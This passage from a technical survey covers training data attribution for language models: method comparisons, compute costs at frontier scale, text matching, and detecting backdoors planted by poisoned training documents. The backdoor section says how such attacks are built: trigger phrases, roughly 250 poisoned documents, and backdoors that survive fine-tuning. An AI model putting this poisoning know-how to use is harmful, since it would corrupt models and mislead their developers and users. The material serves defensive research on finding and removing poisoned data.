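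Each of these models came from a single training run, so some of the differences between methods could be due to chance.

### When simpler methods do as well

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested attribution methods on three practical tasks: choosing training data, finding harmful examples and tracing facts. No method was best on all three.

In one experiment on choosing pretraining data, a model with a billion parameters was trained further on the documents each method selected, and its scores on seven tests were averaged. Starting from an early checkpoint, the average was 46.7% with random selection, 47.5% with BM25 and 47.6% with gradient similarity. A classifier that rates how educational a document is reached 47.7% with about a tenth of the computing that gradient similarity needed. Starting from a later checkpoint, the classifier scored highest. These results use the best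 sampling setting for each method, and at other settings some methods did worse than random selection.

Gradient methods did worse at selecting data for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model. Gradient similarity and LESS, a gradient method designed for this purpose, both scored slightly below the average for random selection on all three target tasks. The gaps were often no larger than the differences between random selections, so the safest conclusion is that the extra computation did not improve the selection. A method that compares the model's internal activations beat random selection on two of the tasks.

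Jiao and colleagues tested how well attribution methods find harmful training data by mixing fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations. They measured average precision, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every safe one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, activation similarity scored 0.989 and LESS scored 0.627. They then added safe examples that resemble the unsafe ones, in which the model refuses a harmful request. Developers use examples like these to train chatbots to be safe. Activation similarity fell to 0.585 and LESS to 0.372, while WildGuard, a classifier built to recognize harmful conversations, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. A developer who used attribution scores to clean a training set could therefore delete the examples that make the chatbot safe.

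For tracing facts, Jiao and colleagues changed names in the supporting documents, such as Microsoft to Google, so that the documents shared fewer words with the query. On the same 8-billion-parameter model, gradient similarity then placed 62.6% of the supporting documents in the top 50, compared with 31.3% for BM25. Activation similarity, which they count as a baseline, found 62.5%, and gradient similarity without scaling the gradients to equal length found only 22.6%. These last two results conflict with their conclusion that attribution methods consistently beat the simple baselines once word overlap no longer helps.

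Activation similarity had an average recall of only 0.00 to 0.14 in the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, probably because activations at the end of a text mostly reflect what kind of text it is. This helps distinguish harmful conversations from ordinary ones, but not cheat sheets about different made-up functions from each other.

### How far the methods agree

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, directly compared the scores of 12 methods. They fine-tuned seven language models on five datasets and ranked 1,000 training documents for each of the 35 resulting models. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate models that represent a text's meaning as numbers, and shared words.

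One measure of agreement is how often one method's scores correctly predict which of two documents another method will rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Only pairs of methods from the same family consistently exceeded 75%. Across families, accuracy exceeded 65% only between methods based on shared words and those based on meaning. Rankings by gradients and by meaning were almost uncorrelated. The pattern was much the same across model sizes and developers.

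Even within the gradient family, the rankings did not always match. Plain gradient similarity predicted a Hessian-based influence function's choices well, but the average correlation between their rankings was close to zero. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that methods can agree on the relative importance of two documents while disagreeing on the full ranking.

Another possible explanation is that the two methods agree for some queries and rank documents in nearly opposite orders for others. The prediction rule has one adjustable number per query, so it can only keep the first method's order or reverse it. It would therefore predict well in both cases, while the correlations would cancel out across queries. A document near the top of one list could then be near the bottom of the other, so an author's payment could depend heavily on which method was used.

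Schoenegger and Roth also read 60 comparisons to see why the lists differed. BM25 often matched standard phrases that recur in prompts. The methods based on gradients, internal states and meaning sometimes grouped refusals of harmful requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date, despite their different topics. Both are stock replies, so a method sensitive to the form of an answer could reasonably group them.

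None of this shows which family is right, because the study did not measure accuracy.

### Choosing a method

BM25 is worth running every time. In the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, it ranked 5,000 documents in about six seconds on an ordinary processor, while the job that computed EK-FAC and two simpler gradient methods took 39 hours on a graphics processor. BM25 may be all the developer needs to find pages that state the Moon claim, as long as someone reads the results to separate those pages from ones that deny it. When looking for causes, the developer can compare BM25's ranking with a slower method's to see how much of the slower method's ranking comes from shared words.

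EK-FAC with log-odds gradients is the best-supported method for choosing which documents to remove so that a chatbot stops making a false claim. TRAK with the same correction did nearly as well in the removal test and takes much less computing, but it is a poor choice if the training data contains many short look-alikes. With either method, the developer should check what other knowledge the chatbot loses when the documents are removed. Comparing the lengths of the top-ranked documents with those of the whole collection can quickly reveal a bias toward short texts.

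K-FAC is a sensible starting point for tracing a grammatical habit, with scores based on the difference between a correct and an incorrect sentence. A purpose-built classifier, if one exists, is safer for finding harmful examples, because attribution methods confuse them with refusals. If there is no such classifier, activation similarity is the best first attempt. For choosing training data, a quality classifier or activation similarity is worth trying before computing gradients.

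Methods from different families can disagree even when both work correctly, because one may be finding pages that state a claim and the other pages that caused the model to make it. Agreement between two methods from the same family adds little independent support, since both may share a flaw such as a preference for short texts.

Because the methods disagree, a dishonest investigator can also choose whichever one supports a desired conclusion, as Schoenegger and Roth warn. Investigators can guard against this by naming their method in advance and publishing the other methods' rankings too. If only one family of methods ranks a document highly, the score does not justify an accusation or payment that depends on that document without a removal test.

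## Attribution on models and datasets of frontier size

To trace the Moon claim in a very large chatbot, a developer needs attribution scores that are feasible to compute, can be checked, and are correct. Researchers have made the most progress on computing them. They have scored millions of fine-tuning examples for a 70-billion-parameter model and a whole pretraining set of 160 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model. Checking the scores is much harder because it normally requires retraining the model many times, so the evidence that they are correct comes mostly from small models.

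### What a search would cost

Calculating a gradient for every training document takes more computing than any other step. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn et al., 2024), which introduced LoGra, estimates that it takes about as much as training on the whole dataset once. With an 8-billion-parameter model, one A100 GPU processed about 4,700 tokens per second. The paper puts rental prices at about $4 an hour for the GPU and $0.03 an hour for a terabyte of storage.

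Later work made the stored gradients smaller. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) stored about 300 kilobytes per document for a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. Scoring 2.2 million documents for 1,000 queries took 470 seconds on one processor.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the resources needed to search 6 trillion tokens in 4 billion documents, about the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, using a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

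| Step | Calculation | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute every gradient once | 6 trillion tokens ÷ 5,000 per second | 330,000 processor-hours | $1.3 million |
| Store the compressed gradients | 4 billion documents × 300 kilobytes | 1.2 petabytes | $320,000 a year |
| Score 1,000 queries | 470 seconds × (4 billion ÷ 2.2 million) | 240 processor-hours | $950 |

The cost of the first step grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the step would cost about $13 million for a model ten times as large. A batch of 1,000 queries costs $950, or about a dollar per query. Tracing only the Moon claim would still cost much of the $950, because the program has to read every stored gradient regardless of the number of queries.

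Storing gradients is worthwhile because recomputing them takes so much processor time. A full gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, so EK-FAC, which doesn't compress gradients, has to recompute them for each batch of queries. Choe and colleagues estimate that EK-FAC would need 11,300 processor-hours to score a billion tokens for 256 queries. At the same rate, 6 trillion tokens would take 68 million processor-hours and cost $270 million.

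Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reduced the computation EK-FAC needs by compressing the gradients of 80 queries and scoring them all in one pass over the documents. But they say that ranking a full pretraining set for a single query would still take about as much computation as pretraining.

Compression is also difficult at this scale. An ordinary random projection from 8 billion parameters to 4,000 numbers would need a 128-terabyte matrix. LoGra compresses layer by layer, using matrices that total only about 1 gigabyte, and produces a small grid of numbers per layer for each document.

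LoRIF shrinks the grid further by storing one column and one row whose products approximate its entries. A 100-by-100 grid has 10,000 numbers, while the column and row together have 200. For Olmo 3, this cut storage from 1,639 gigabytes to 81 with slightly worse tail-patch results. Li and colleagues got better results by using some of the saved space to start from a larger grid. At 647 gigabytes, one training step on the top examples raised the probability of the output by 0.99%, compared with 0.55% for LoGra.

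### The largest runs

The table lists the largest searches with each method. The first row is Anthropic's 2023 work, and the row for Chang and colleagues is TrackStar.

| Work | Largest model | Data searched | Check | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* | 52 billion parameters | Pretraining passages, many chosen by word matching | Agreement with the PBRF | Influence is more abstract in larger models |
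| Ruis and colleagues | 35 billion | 5 million pretraining documents (2.5 billion tokens) | Removal from a fine-tuning set, with a 7-billion-parameter model | Math answers draw on documents that show a method |
| Chang and colleagues | 8 billion | All 365 million pretraining passages (160 billion tokens) | One extra training step | Influential passages often don't state the fact |
| Choe and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 billion tokens of web text | Retraining of small models only | Top passages often resemble the output |
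| Li and colleagues | 70 billion | 3.8 million fine-tuning examples | One extra training step | Top examples have about twice the effect of LoGra's |

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, a study from Anthropic, traced a chatbot's answers using four smaller models. Influence patterns varied a lot with model size, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to the chatbot itself. The study also covered only pretraining, so its scores help explain why a model was able to give an answer before fine-tuning, but not why the finished chatbot gave that answer rather than another.

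Choe and colleagues had a more basic problem because they did not have Llama 3's training data. They instead searched a public collection of web text and assumed that most of it was also in the 15 trillion tokens the model had trained on. For an answer about manipulating dreams, the top passage was from a scientific article on inducing lucid dreams. The article is a plausible source, but it can't have influenced the answer if Llama 3 never trained on it.

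### Facts and methods

Ruis and colleagues used two models from Cohere's Command R series, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple math questions, such as finding the slope of a line through two points, and ranked 5 million pretraining documents for each answer.

Documents that helped with one slope question usually helped with others, while the factual questions mostly had no such overlap. For 55% of the factual questions, the smaller model's top 500 documents included one with the answer, compared with only 7.4% of the math questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. However, its top 100 documents for every slope question included some that gave the slope formula or code for calculating a slope.

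Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned a method from many documents rather than just looking up answers. But their sample of 5 million documents is small. If the full set had 4 billion, each document would have about a 1 in 800 chance of being in the sample, so the documents that mattered most for the math answers could be missing.

They consider this unlikely because the sample contained documents with steps from many of the arithmetic answers, and those documents did not rank near the top. They also tried control questions that looked like the math questions but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no shared influence. This is good evidence that the overlap did not come only from similar wording. The study leaves out the fine-tuning data and the model's attention layers, so it can't fully explain where the answers came from.

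The sampling problem is worse for the Moon claim. The documents behind a factual answer tend to be more specific, so a developer who searches a sample may find only weakly influential pages and have no way to tell that a more influential one is missing.

### Why influential passages may not state the fact

TrackStar avoids the sampling problem by searching everything its model trained on. It scores a passage in four steps.

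1. Compute the gradient of the loss and divide each entry by its typical size during training, so that a few unusually large entries don't dominate.
2. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection.
3. Apply a curvature correction that reduces the weight of directions common to many passages or many queries. This stops a passage from scoring well just because it has the same sentence pattern as the question.
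4. Scale the result to a length of 1 and take its dot product with the query's gradient, treated in the same way.

The last scaling step greatly improves the results. One extra training step on the top passages raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11% with the full method, 1.95% with scaling alone, and 0.04% with neither scaling nor the curvature correction. The last figure is surprising because the unscaled dot product is supposed to predict the effect of a small training step. Chang and colleagues found that the unscaled version often ranked long, irrelevant passages highly because they had large gradients, and they think the corrections work mainly by removing noise.

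TrackStar finds more influential passages than BM25 but fewer that state the fact, and the passages it chose suggest several reasons why. About 62% of the passages contained at least part of the answer, which could make the model more likely to give that answer whatever the question. The model correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California, so the model may have guessed the city from the Ethiopian name. In another example, a top passage said that a man was born in Amsterdam, which would help the model guess that his native language was Dutch.

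The top passages came closest to being sources in the ordinary sense when the fact appeared between 100 and 1,000 times in the training data. Close to 40% of the top passages for these facts stated the fact, and about another 40% matched at least one of the names in it. Some of the remaining passages were mistakes, such as the top passage for the founding of Cadillac in Detroit, which was an announcement for a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia.

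The test probably exaggerates the gap between the two methods. It favors TrackStar because it measures the effect of one extra training step, which is what gradients predict. Retrieving passages that state a fact favors BM25 because the questions are mostly names that also appear in those passages. The gap may also be smaller for more capable models, since TrackStar gave higher ranks to passages that state the fact when models were larger and trained for longer.

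### Checking scores without retraining everything

Li and colleagues relied on the tail-patch test for their large models, which would have taken too much compute to retrain. They justified this with results from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, where gradient methods that did well on tail-patching also had high linear datamodeling scores. This did not hold for activation similarity. The comparison therefore supports using tail-patching to choose between two gradient methods, but not between a gradient method and another kind of method.

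On the 70-billion-parameter model, Apertus, a training step on LoRIF's top examples raised the probability of the output by 0.39%, compared with 0.18% for LoGra. The researchers could not reproduce the original training settings, so they chose the step size and batch size by hand. They also used Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how relevant the top training example was to each of 1,000 outputs. LoRIF's average was 2.9 out of 5, and 16% of its top examples were rated completely irrelevant, compared with 41% of LoGra's. The TrackStar results show that relevance is weak evidence of influence, but an investigator who has to read the examples would still prefer LoRIF's list.

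LoRIF's compression could be greatly reducing its accuracy at this size. The large runs kept only one column and one row per layer. On GPT-2, that setting lowered the linear datamodeling score to 0.21, from 0.35 with the full grid. The loss may be smaller for Apertus, whose gradients are easier to compress, but nobody has measured it by retraining.

The most direct check in the study used GPT-2 and only 1,024 training passages. Li and colleagues removed 50 of the passages one at a time, with 50 random seeds for each, for a total of 2,550 training runs. LoRIF's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, and LoGra's had 0.36. Averaging over 50 seeds makes this a fairly clean test of leave-one-out effects, but the agreement was only moderate, even with so few passages.

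Two software libraries make this kind of checking easier. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) provides the first open-source versions of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar. To compare four methods, the team fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times on different subsets.

| Method | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | 0.18 |

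Quirke and colleagues recommend TrackStar for the largest datasets, although it was the least accurate method, because it stores small gradients and can reuse them for any query. MAGIC was nearly perfect but has to work backward through the whole training run. They advise using the method closest to MAGIC that the budget allows.

MAGIC has also been tested on a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 130 million tokens, mostly from text related to biological hazards. The fine-tuning trained small added matrices and left the original weights unchanged. MAGIC then scored each token for its effect on a biosecurity test. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of tokens and retraining raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. This is a clear success and one of the few retraining checks on a model of this size, although it tests the tokens only as a group.

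The other library, *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), is designed to record gradients during ordinary training without changes to the training program. It was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. It ran on models with up to 110 billion parameters, but those tests measured speed and memory on only 512 passages, so they don't show that the scores are accurate at that size.

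Accuracy tests with dattri-LLM used models with up to 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model further on 512 short passages, then repeated the run 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. For GPT-2, estimates from a method that follows the AdamW optimizer had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, slightly above MAGIC's 0.83. With batches of 32, each run had 16 updates. Errors had little time to build up, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate the method would be for a pretraining run with hundreds of thousands of updates.

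Limited computing power also affects studies of fine-tuning. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested attribution on a shortened version of Olmo's fine-tuning because the full run required too much computation.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes a different standard, under which attribution should be judged by how much it improves pretraining decisions compared with other methods at the same cost. Developers already compare possible training mixes, so this test would fit their work better than one that requires hundreds of retrainings. However, it would not settle who deserves credit or blame because, as the paper points out, the examples that most influenced a model are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

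### What the large runs leave out

Even the largest search of pretraining data is small by current standards. Olmo 3's pretraining mix has about 37 times as many tokens as the set TrackStar searched. Choe and colleagues' sample was one fifteen-thousandth the size of Llama 3's training set. The 70-billion-parameter run covered at most 2 billion tokens of fine-tuning data, since it used only the first 512 tokens of each example. Larger datasets also make each document's influence smaller, so errors that hardly matter in a small test could hide that influence in a large one.

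None of the five runs traced behavior back to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it generates itself, so no fixed list of documents exists before training begins. Removing one practice question would change the model's answers to later questions, and therefore much of the later training data.

Bergson includes a reinforcement-learning loss, which is useful for describing a behavior that has no single right answer. For example, to trace a chatbot's tendency to repeat myths about space, the developer could generate several answers to one question and have another model rate how strongly each shows the tendency. Bergson then combines the answers' gradients according to their ratings and uses the result as the query. In the worked example, it still traces the behavior to ordinary training examples.

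Attribution can also miss the original source of a claim when the training data includes text written by other models. Suppose the chatbot learned the Moon claim from a practice conversation that an older chatbot wrote. A perfect method would identify that conversation, but the older chatbot may have learned the claim from a travel blog. Finding the blog would require a second search using the older chatbot's weights and training data, which may belong to a different company.

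### Matching text

Text matching already works on trillions of tokens. OLMoTrace searches the 4.6 trillion tokens used in all stages of training one of the Allen Institute's Olmo 2 models. It runs on one machine with 64 virtual processor cores, 40 terabytes of fast disk and no graphics processors. The disk space is about a thirtieth of the storage estimated for gradients.

The search is fast because the training data is sorted in advance. The index lists every position in the text, ordered alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find the longest match for the words starting at a given point in an answer, the program looks up where those words would fall in the index. The longest match must be at one of the two neighboring entries, so one lookup is enough. The program runs the lookups for all starting points in the answer at the same time.

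It then keeps the passages whose words are least likely to occur together by chance. Answers in the test by Liu and colleagues averaged 458 tokens. For an answer of that length, it keeps about 23 passages, with up to ten documents for each. GPT-4o gave the top document for each answer an average rating of 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 3, so many of the documents were only partly relevant.

Exact matching misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely include a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method's, because every new name broke the match into short pieces that many other documents also contained.

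Matches can also come from the less important parts of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a 32-billion-parameter model's answers to moral questions. About 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only 1% in the decision itself. The low figure doesn't prove that the model reached the decision independently, because the decision is usually the shortest part of the answer. But the matching text gives little help in explaining the decision.

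For the Moon claim, OLMoTrace could quickly find pages containing the words "visible from the Moon". It would miss pages that express the same idea in other words, and a match would show only that the wording overlaps, not that the page led the model to make the claim. Text matching is most useful for checking whether a model has copied something and for finding pages to examine with a slower method.

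### What laboratories have disclosed

Most of the gradient searches published by large AI companies were run on research models. Google DeepMind trained a model on a public dataset of web text for its TrackStar study, and Anthropic used models smaller than its chatbot. The work on Command R comes closest to a company running such a search on its own product, but outsiders can't repeat it because the pretraining data is private.

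*Where the goblins came from* reports a simpler investigation of a newer model, in which OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data for words such as "goblin" to learn why its models used them so often.

Companies also publish general descriptions of their training data, such as Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Nobody can compute attribution scores from a summary, because the computation requires the training documents and the model's weights.

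Outsiders can therefore properly trace a model's behavior to its pretraining data only for fully open models such as Olmo 3. The developers of Llama and Qwen released the final weights but not the earlier checkpoints. Quirke and colleagues note that for such models, MAGIC and SOURCE work only on fine-tuning that the investigator carries out. An outsider could use these methods to find out whether the fine-tuning data taught Llama the Moon claim, but not whether Llama learned it in pretraining.

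## Tracing backdoors to poisoned documents

A developer with the full training set is more likely to trace a backdoor than to trace the Moon claim, which may have thousands of small causes. A backdoor typically comes from a few planted documents that share a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and a model trained without those documents lacks the backdoor. The investigator can therefore compare the model's behavior with and without the trigger, look for documents with something in common, and check the result by retraining without them. A trait that spreads through innocuous-looking data, as in *Phantom Transfer* (2026), is much harder to trace.

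As with the two Moon blogs, removing a single planted document may change nothing, so the investigator has to find and remove the documents as a group.

### How few documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents along with its ordinary data. A poisoned document consisted of part of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

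The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 poisoned documents supplied about 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. If 250 were also enough for Olmo 3, a developer would be looking for one poisoned document in every 15 million.

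The investigator may not have to find every poisoned document. Since 100 documents were too few to create this backdoor, deleting any 150 of the 250 and retraining should disable it. Other backdoors could take fewer documents to create.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that backdoors from pretraining can survive both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on clean data. An investigator who finds a backdoor in a finished chatbot therefore can't rule out any stage of training as its source.

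### When the investigator knows the trigger

Suppose a user reports that a chatbot writes gibberish after a certain phrase. The developer can trace the behavior in five steps.

1. Write pairs of queries. Both queries in a pair contain the same prompt and the same bad output, but only one contains the trigger.
2. Score every document on each pair: difference score = (influence on the bad output with the trigger) − (influence on the same output without it).
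3. Average the scores over all the pairs and read the highest-scoring documents, looking for a shared phrase, source or upload date.
4. Remove the suspicious group and retrain.
5. Try the new model with and without the trigger. If the behavior remains, compute new scores and repeat.

The subtraction removes the influence of documents that make gibberish more likely in general. Suppose a planted document scores 0.8 with the trigger and 0.1 without it, while a corrupted file full of random characters scores 0.9 both times. The file would rank first on the triggered query alone, but after subtraction it scores 0 and the planted document scores 0.7. How much the subtraction helps depends on the behavior. In grammar experiments, Sindlinger and colleagues found that it changed the rankings little for some patterns but was essential for reflexive pronouns and for words that need a negative.

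Scoring fine-tuning data is now fairly quick. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight processors by dropping the curvature correction and computing gradients for only the model's last four blocks.

If the trigger is a rare phrase, the developer should start with a text search, which may find every planted document at once. Attribution is more useful when the trigger is a common phrase, a writing style or a combination of circumstances. The developer should check the attribution results for statements that link the trigger to the bad behavior, as well as for examples of the behavior. The planted documents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* stated this link as a fact, and the model later acted on it.

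This test, like any removal test, needs a comparison with random removals of the same size. *TraceGuard* (2026), which presents a defense for models that handle both images and text, includes that control and also removes every poisoned example to see how the model then behaves. A real investigator can run only the random control, because they don't have the full list of poisoned documents.

Retraining a large model may be too expensive, but the developer could instead add the suspicious group of documents to the training data of a small model and see whether the backdoor appears. Souly and colleagues' results suggest this could work, because the same 250 documents created the backdoor in models of every size they tested. Training their 600-million-parameter model takes about 1/470 of the computing needed for their 13-billion-parameter model. If the backdoor appears, the test would show that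 the group is enough to create it, but not that the developer has found every planted document.

### Why early methods missed the planted examples

Influence methods once did badly at tracing backdoors to poisoned data, even in a very easy test. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, trained image classifiers on 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes, plus 150 images of a handwritten zero labeled as airplanes. These classifiers labeled every new zero an airplane, while classifiers trained without the 150 images labeled new zeros frog and airplane almost equally often. Of the four standard methods tested, none consistently ranked the training zeros among the five most influential images for a new zero.

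The cause was the low-loss penalty. The classifiers learned the zeros quickly, so the zeros' gradients became tiny. Hammoudeh and Lowd's solution, renormalized influence, divides each gradient by its length so that only its direction counts. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 0), a planted example's is (0.01, 0) and an innocent example's is (3, 4). The ordinary dot products are 0.01 for the planted example and 3 for the innocent one, so the innocent example ranks first. Renormalization changes them to 1 and 0.6, which reverses the ranking.

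The most effective version renormalized TracIn's scores at checkpoints throughout training and added them up. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested it on four published attacks. For each attack, they started from a single input it had caused the model to misclassify, removed the training examples with unusually high scores, and retrained until the model got that input right.

| Attack | Success rate before removal | Planted examples removed | Innocent examples removed |
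|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits, with a burst of noise as the trigger | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Photographs, with altered pixels or faint noise as the trigger | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Movie reviews, aimed at one phrase | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Photographs, aimed at one image | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% |

The procedure runs until it has fixed the input it starts from, so its effect on other inputs is better evidence that it works. For the spoken digits, running it on one input lowered the attack's success rate on all inputs from 100% to 4.7%.

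In language models, scaling gradients to equal length helped TrackStar, but it favors short texts and did little to help find backdoors in fine-tuned chatbots.

### Poisoned and contaminated fine-tuning data

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaces parameter gradients with representation gradients, which describe how the model's internal activations should change to make an output more likely. Its method, RepT, describes each training example by two vectors from one layer of the model: the activations at the last token of the prompt and the representation gradient at the first token of the response. It scores each example by the cosine similarity between its vectors and the query's.

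A test of RepT, an attribution method, used three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. In 250 of these examples, the instruction began with the trigger "TY" and the response contained an insult. The backdoor then worked more than 99% of the time. On average, at least 99.7% of the 250 examples RepT ranked highest were planted. The best parameter-gradient method had an average precision of 0.113, compared with about 0.05 for random ranking. The poor performers included LESS and a version of TracIn with normalized gradients, both of which adjust for gradient length.

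A second test of contaminated facts mixed 900 ordinary examples with 100 that contained an error, such as giving silver's chemical symbol as Na instead of Ag. The models repeated the planted errors on 78% to 87% of test questions. Between 88% and 98% of RepT's 100 top-ranked examples contained the relevant error, compared with 34% to 53% for the best competing method in each setting.

These results show that RepT can recognize planted examples, but the backdoor test was easy. A text search for instructions beginning with "TY" would have found all 250. Li and colleagues did not compare RepT with text search or retrain the model without the examples RepT found. RepT also needs a boundary between prompt and response, which ordinary web pages lack.

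In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed a test in which searching the training data for the trigger would not isolate the poisoned examples. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions so that a trigger led to a wrong answer in some contexts but not in others. The training data also included harmless examples with the same trigger and the correct answer. The backdoor worked 80.9% of the time.

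The researchers compared several ways to measure the behavior, including the loss on the whole response and the answer's logit, which is the raw score the model gives an answer before converting scores into probabilities. The table shows the average precision for finding the poisoned examples.

| Method | Loss on the whole response | Logit of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.872 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.092 | 0.221 |
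| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.193 |
| LESS | 0.091 | 0.183 |

Random ranking scored 0.105, so three of the four methods did slightly worse than chance with the usual loss. As with the invented functions, averaging over many tokens probably diluted the signal from the few that mattered. TracIn scored much higher than the others, probably because it uses earlier checkpoints, when the model was still learning the backdoor and the poisoned examples had larger gradients.

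Retraining without the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked highest by logit lowered the backdoor's success rate to about 5%, with little change in ordinary accuracy. This is the best evidence so far that attribution can find and disable a backdoor in a language model when text search cannot. Activation similarity did worse, flagging 21% of the harmless examples that contained the trigger, about twice as many as random selection. RepT also uses activations, so it might wrongly flag such examples too.

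No one appears to have published a test of whether attribution can find a backdoor's source in pretraining data. The models that Souly and colleagues trained would suit such a test, because the researchers know exactly which documents they planted.

### Searching without a trigger

A developer who only suspects a backdoor has no bad output to use as a query, so they have to look for unusual documents instead. One sign is high self-influence, a document's influence score when the document itself is the query. A high score suggests that the model could not have predicted the document well without training on it, but this is also true of many innocent documents, such as a list of serial numbers or a page in a rare language. Planted documents can also score low, because each one resembles hundreds of others and the model predicts them all well by the end of training. Without the Hessian, self-influence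 depends only on the gradient's length. In the test on science questions, ranking by gradient length had an average precision of 0.115, barely above chance. Hammoudeh and Lowd likewise found innocent speech recordings with larger gradients than any planted one.

Another approach is to cluster the gradients. Planted documents should push the model in similar directions, so their gradients may form a tight group. But the gradients of thousands of pages with the same cookie notice or software license may also form one. A related method looks for gradients with an unusual structure. *GradSentry* (2026) filters fine-tuning examples by spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly a gradient's strength is spread over different directions. Any such filter needs a cutoff, and the developer must choose it without any known poisoned examples.

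*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a study of models that summarize text, ranks training examples by the size of their average influence on 1,000 clean documents. It keeps the top 20% as suspects and then checks their meaning. This is manageable for a small dataset, but a dataset of 100 million documents would leave 20 million to check. The method also assumes that poisoned examples have unusually large influence scores, which the low-loss penalty can prevent.

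Hammoudeh and Lowd instead searched the model's inputs for ones that triggered an attack. Very few training examples had a strong influence on an ordinary input, but a whole group of them had an exceptionally strong influence on an input that triggered an attack. By looking for such groups, they identified the attacked inputs almost perfectly for three of the four attacks. The method can fail if the planted examples are very few, make up a large share of the data, or are no more influential than ordinary ones. A chatbot's developer could try it on logged conversations, but it would find a backdoor only if someone had already used the trigger in one of them.

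Influence scores can also help an attacker choose which training data to change, as Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge. The same risk applies to schemes that pay contributors based on their scores.

### Why most flagged documents are innocent

Even a very accurate search produces mostly false alarms when poisoned documents are rare. Suppose 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, and a search finds all of them but also flags 0.1% of the clean ones. That accuracy is within the range Hammoudeh and Lowd reported for searches that started from a known attacked input. The search would flag about 100,000 clean documents, so only about one in 400 flagged documents would be poisoned. Reading all the flagged documents at one minute each would take about 1,700 hours.

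The table applies the same search to training sets of different sizes, each with 250 poisoned documents.

| Training set | Innocent documents flagged | Share of flagged documents that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 fine-tuning examples | 5 | 98% |
| 100 million documents | 100,000 | 0.25% |
| 3.87 billion documents, as in Olmo 3's pretraining mix | 3.9 million | 0.006% |

Good results on a few thousand fine-tuning examples are therefore weak evidence that a method would be useful for pretraining data. In a set of 100 million documents, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.00025%, which is 400 times lower, for half of the flagged documents to be poisoned.

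Knowing the trigger shrinks the set of documents to search. If only 2,000 of the 100 million documents contain the trigger phrase, a test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% wrongly flags about two clean ones. If the trigger is unknown, the developer can apply a second test to the flagged documents, such as checking whether they share a phrase that is rare elsewhere. If that test catches 90% of the poisoned documents and also has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it leaves 225 poisoned documents and about 100 clean ones. This works only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes, so two gradient methods would be a poor pair.

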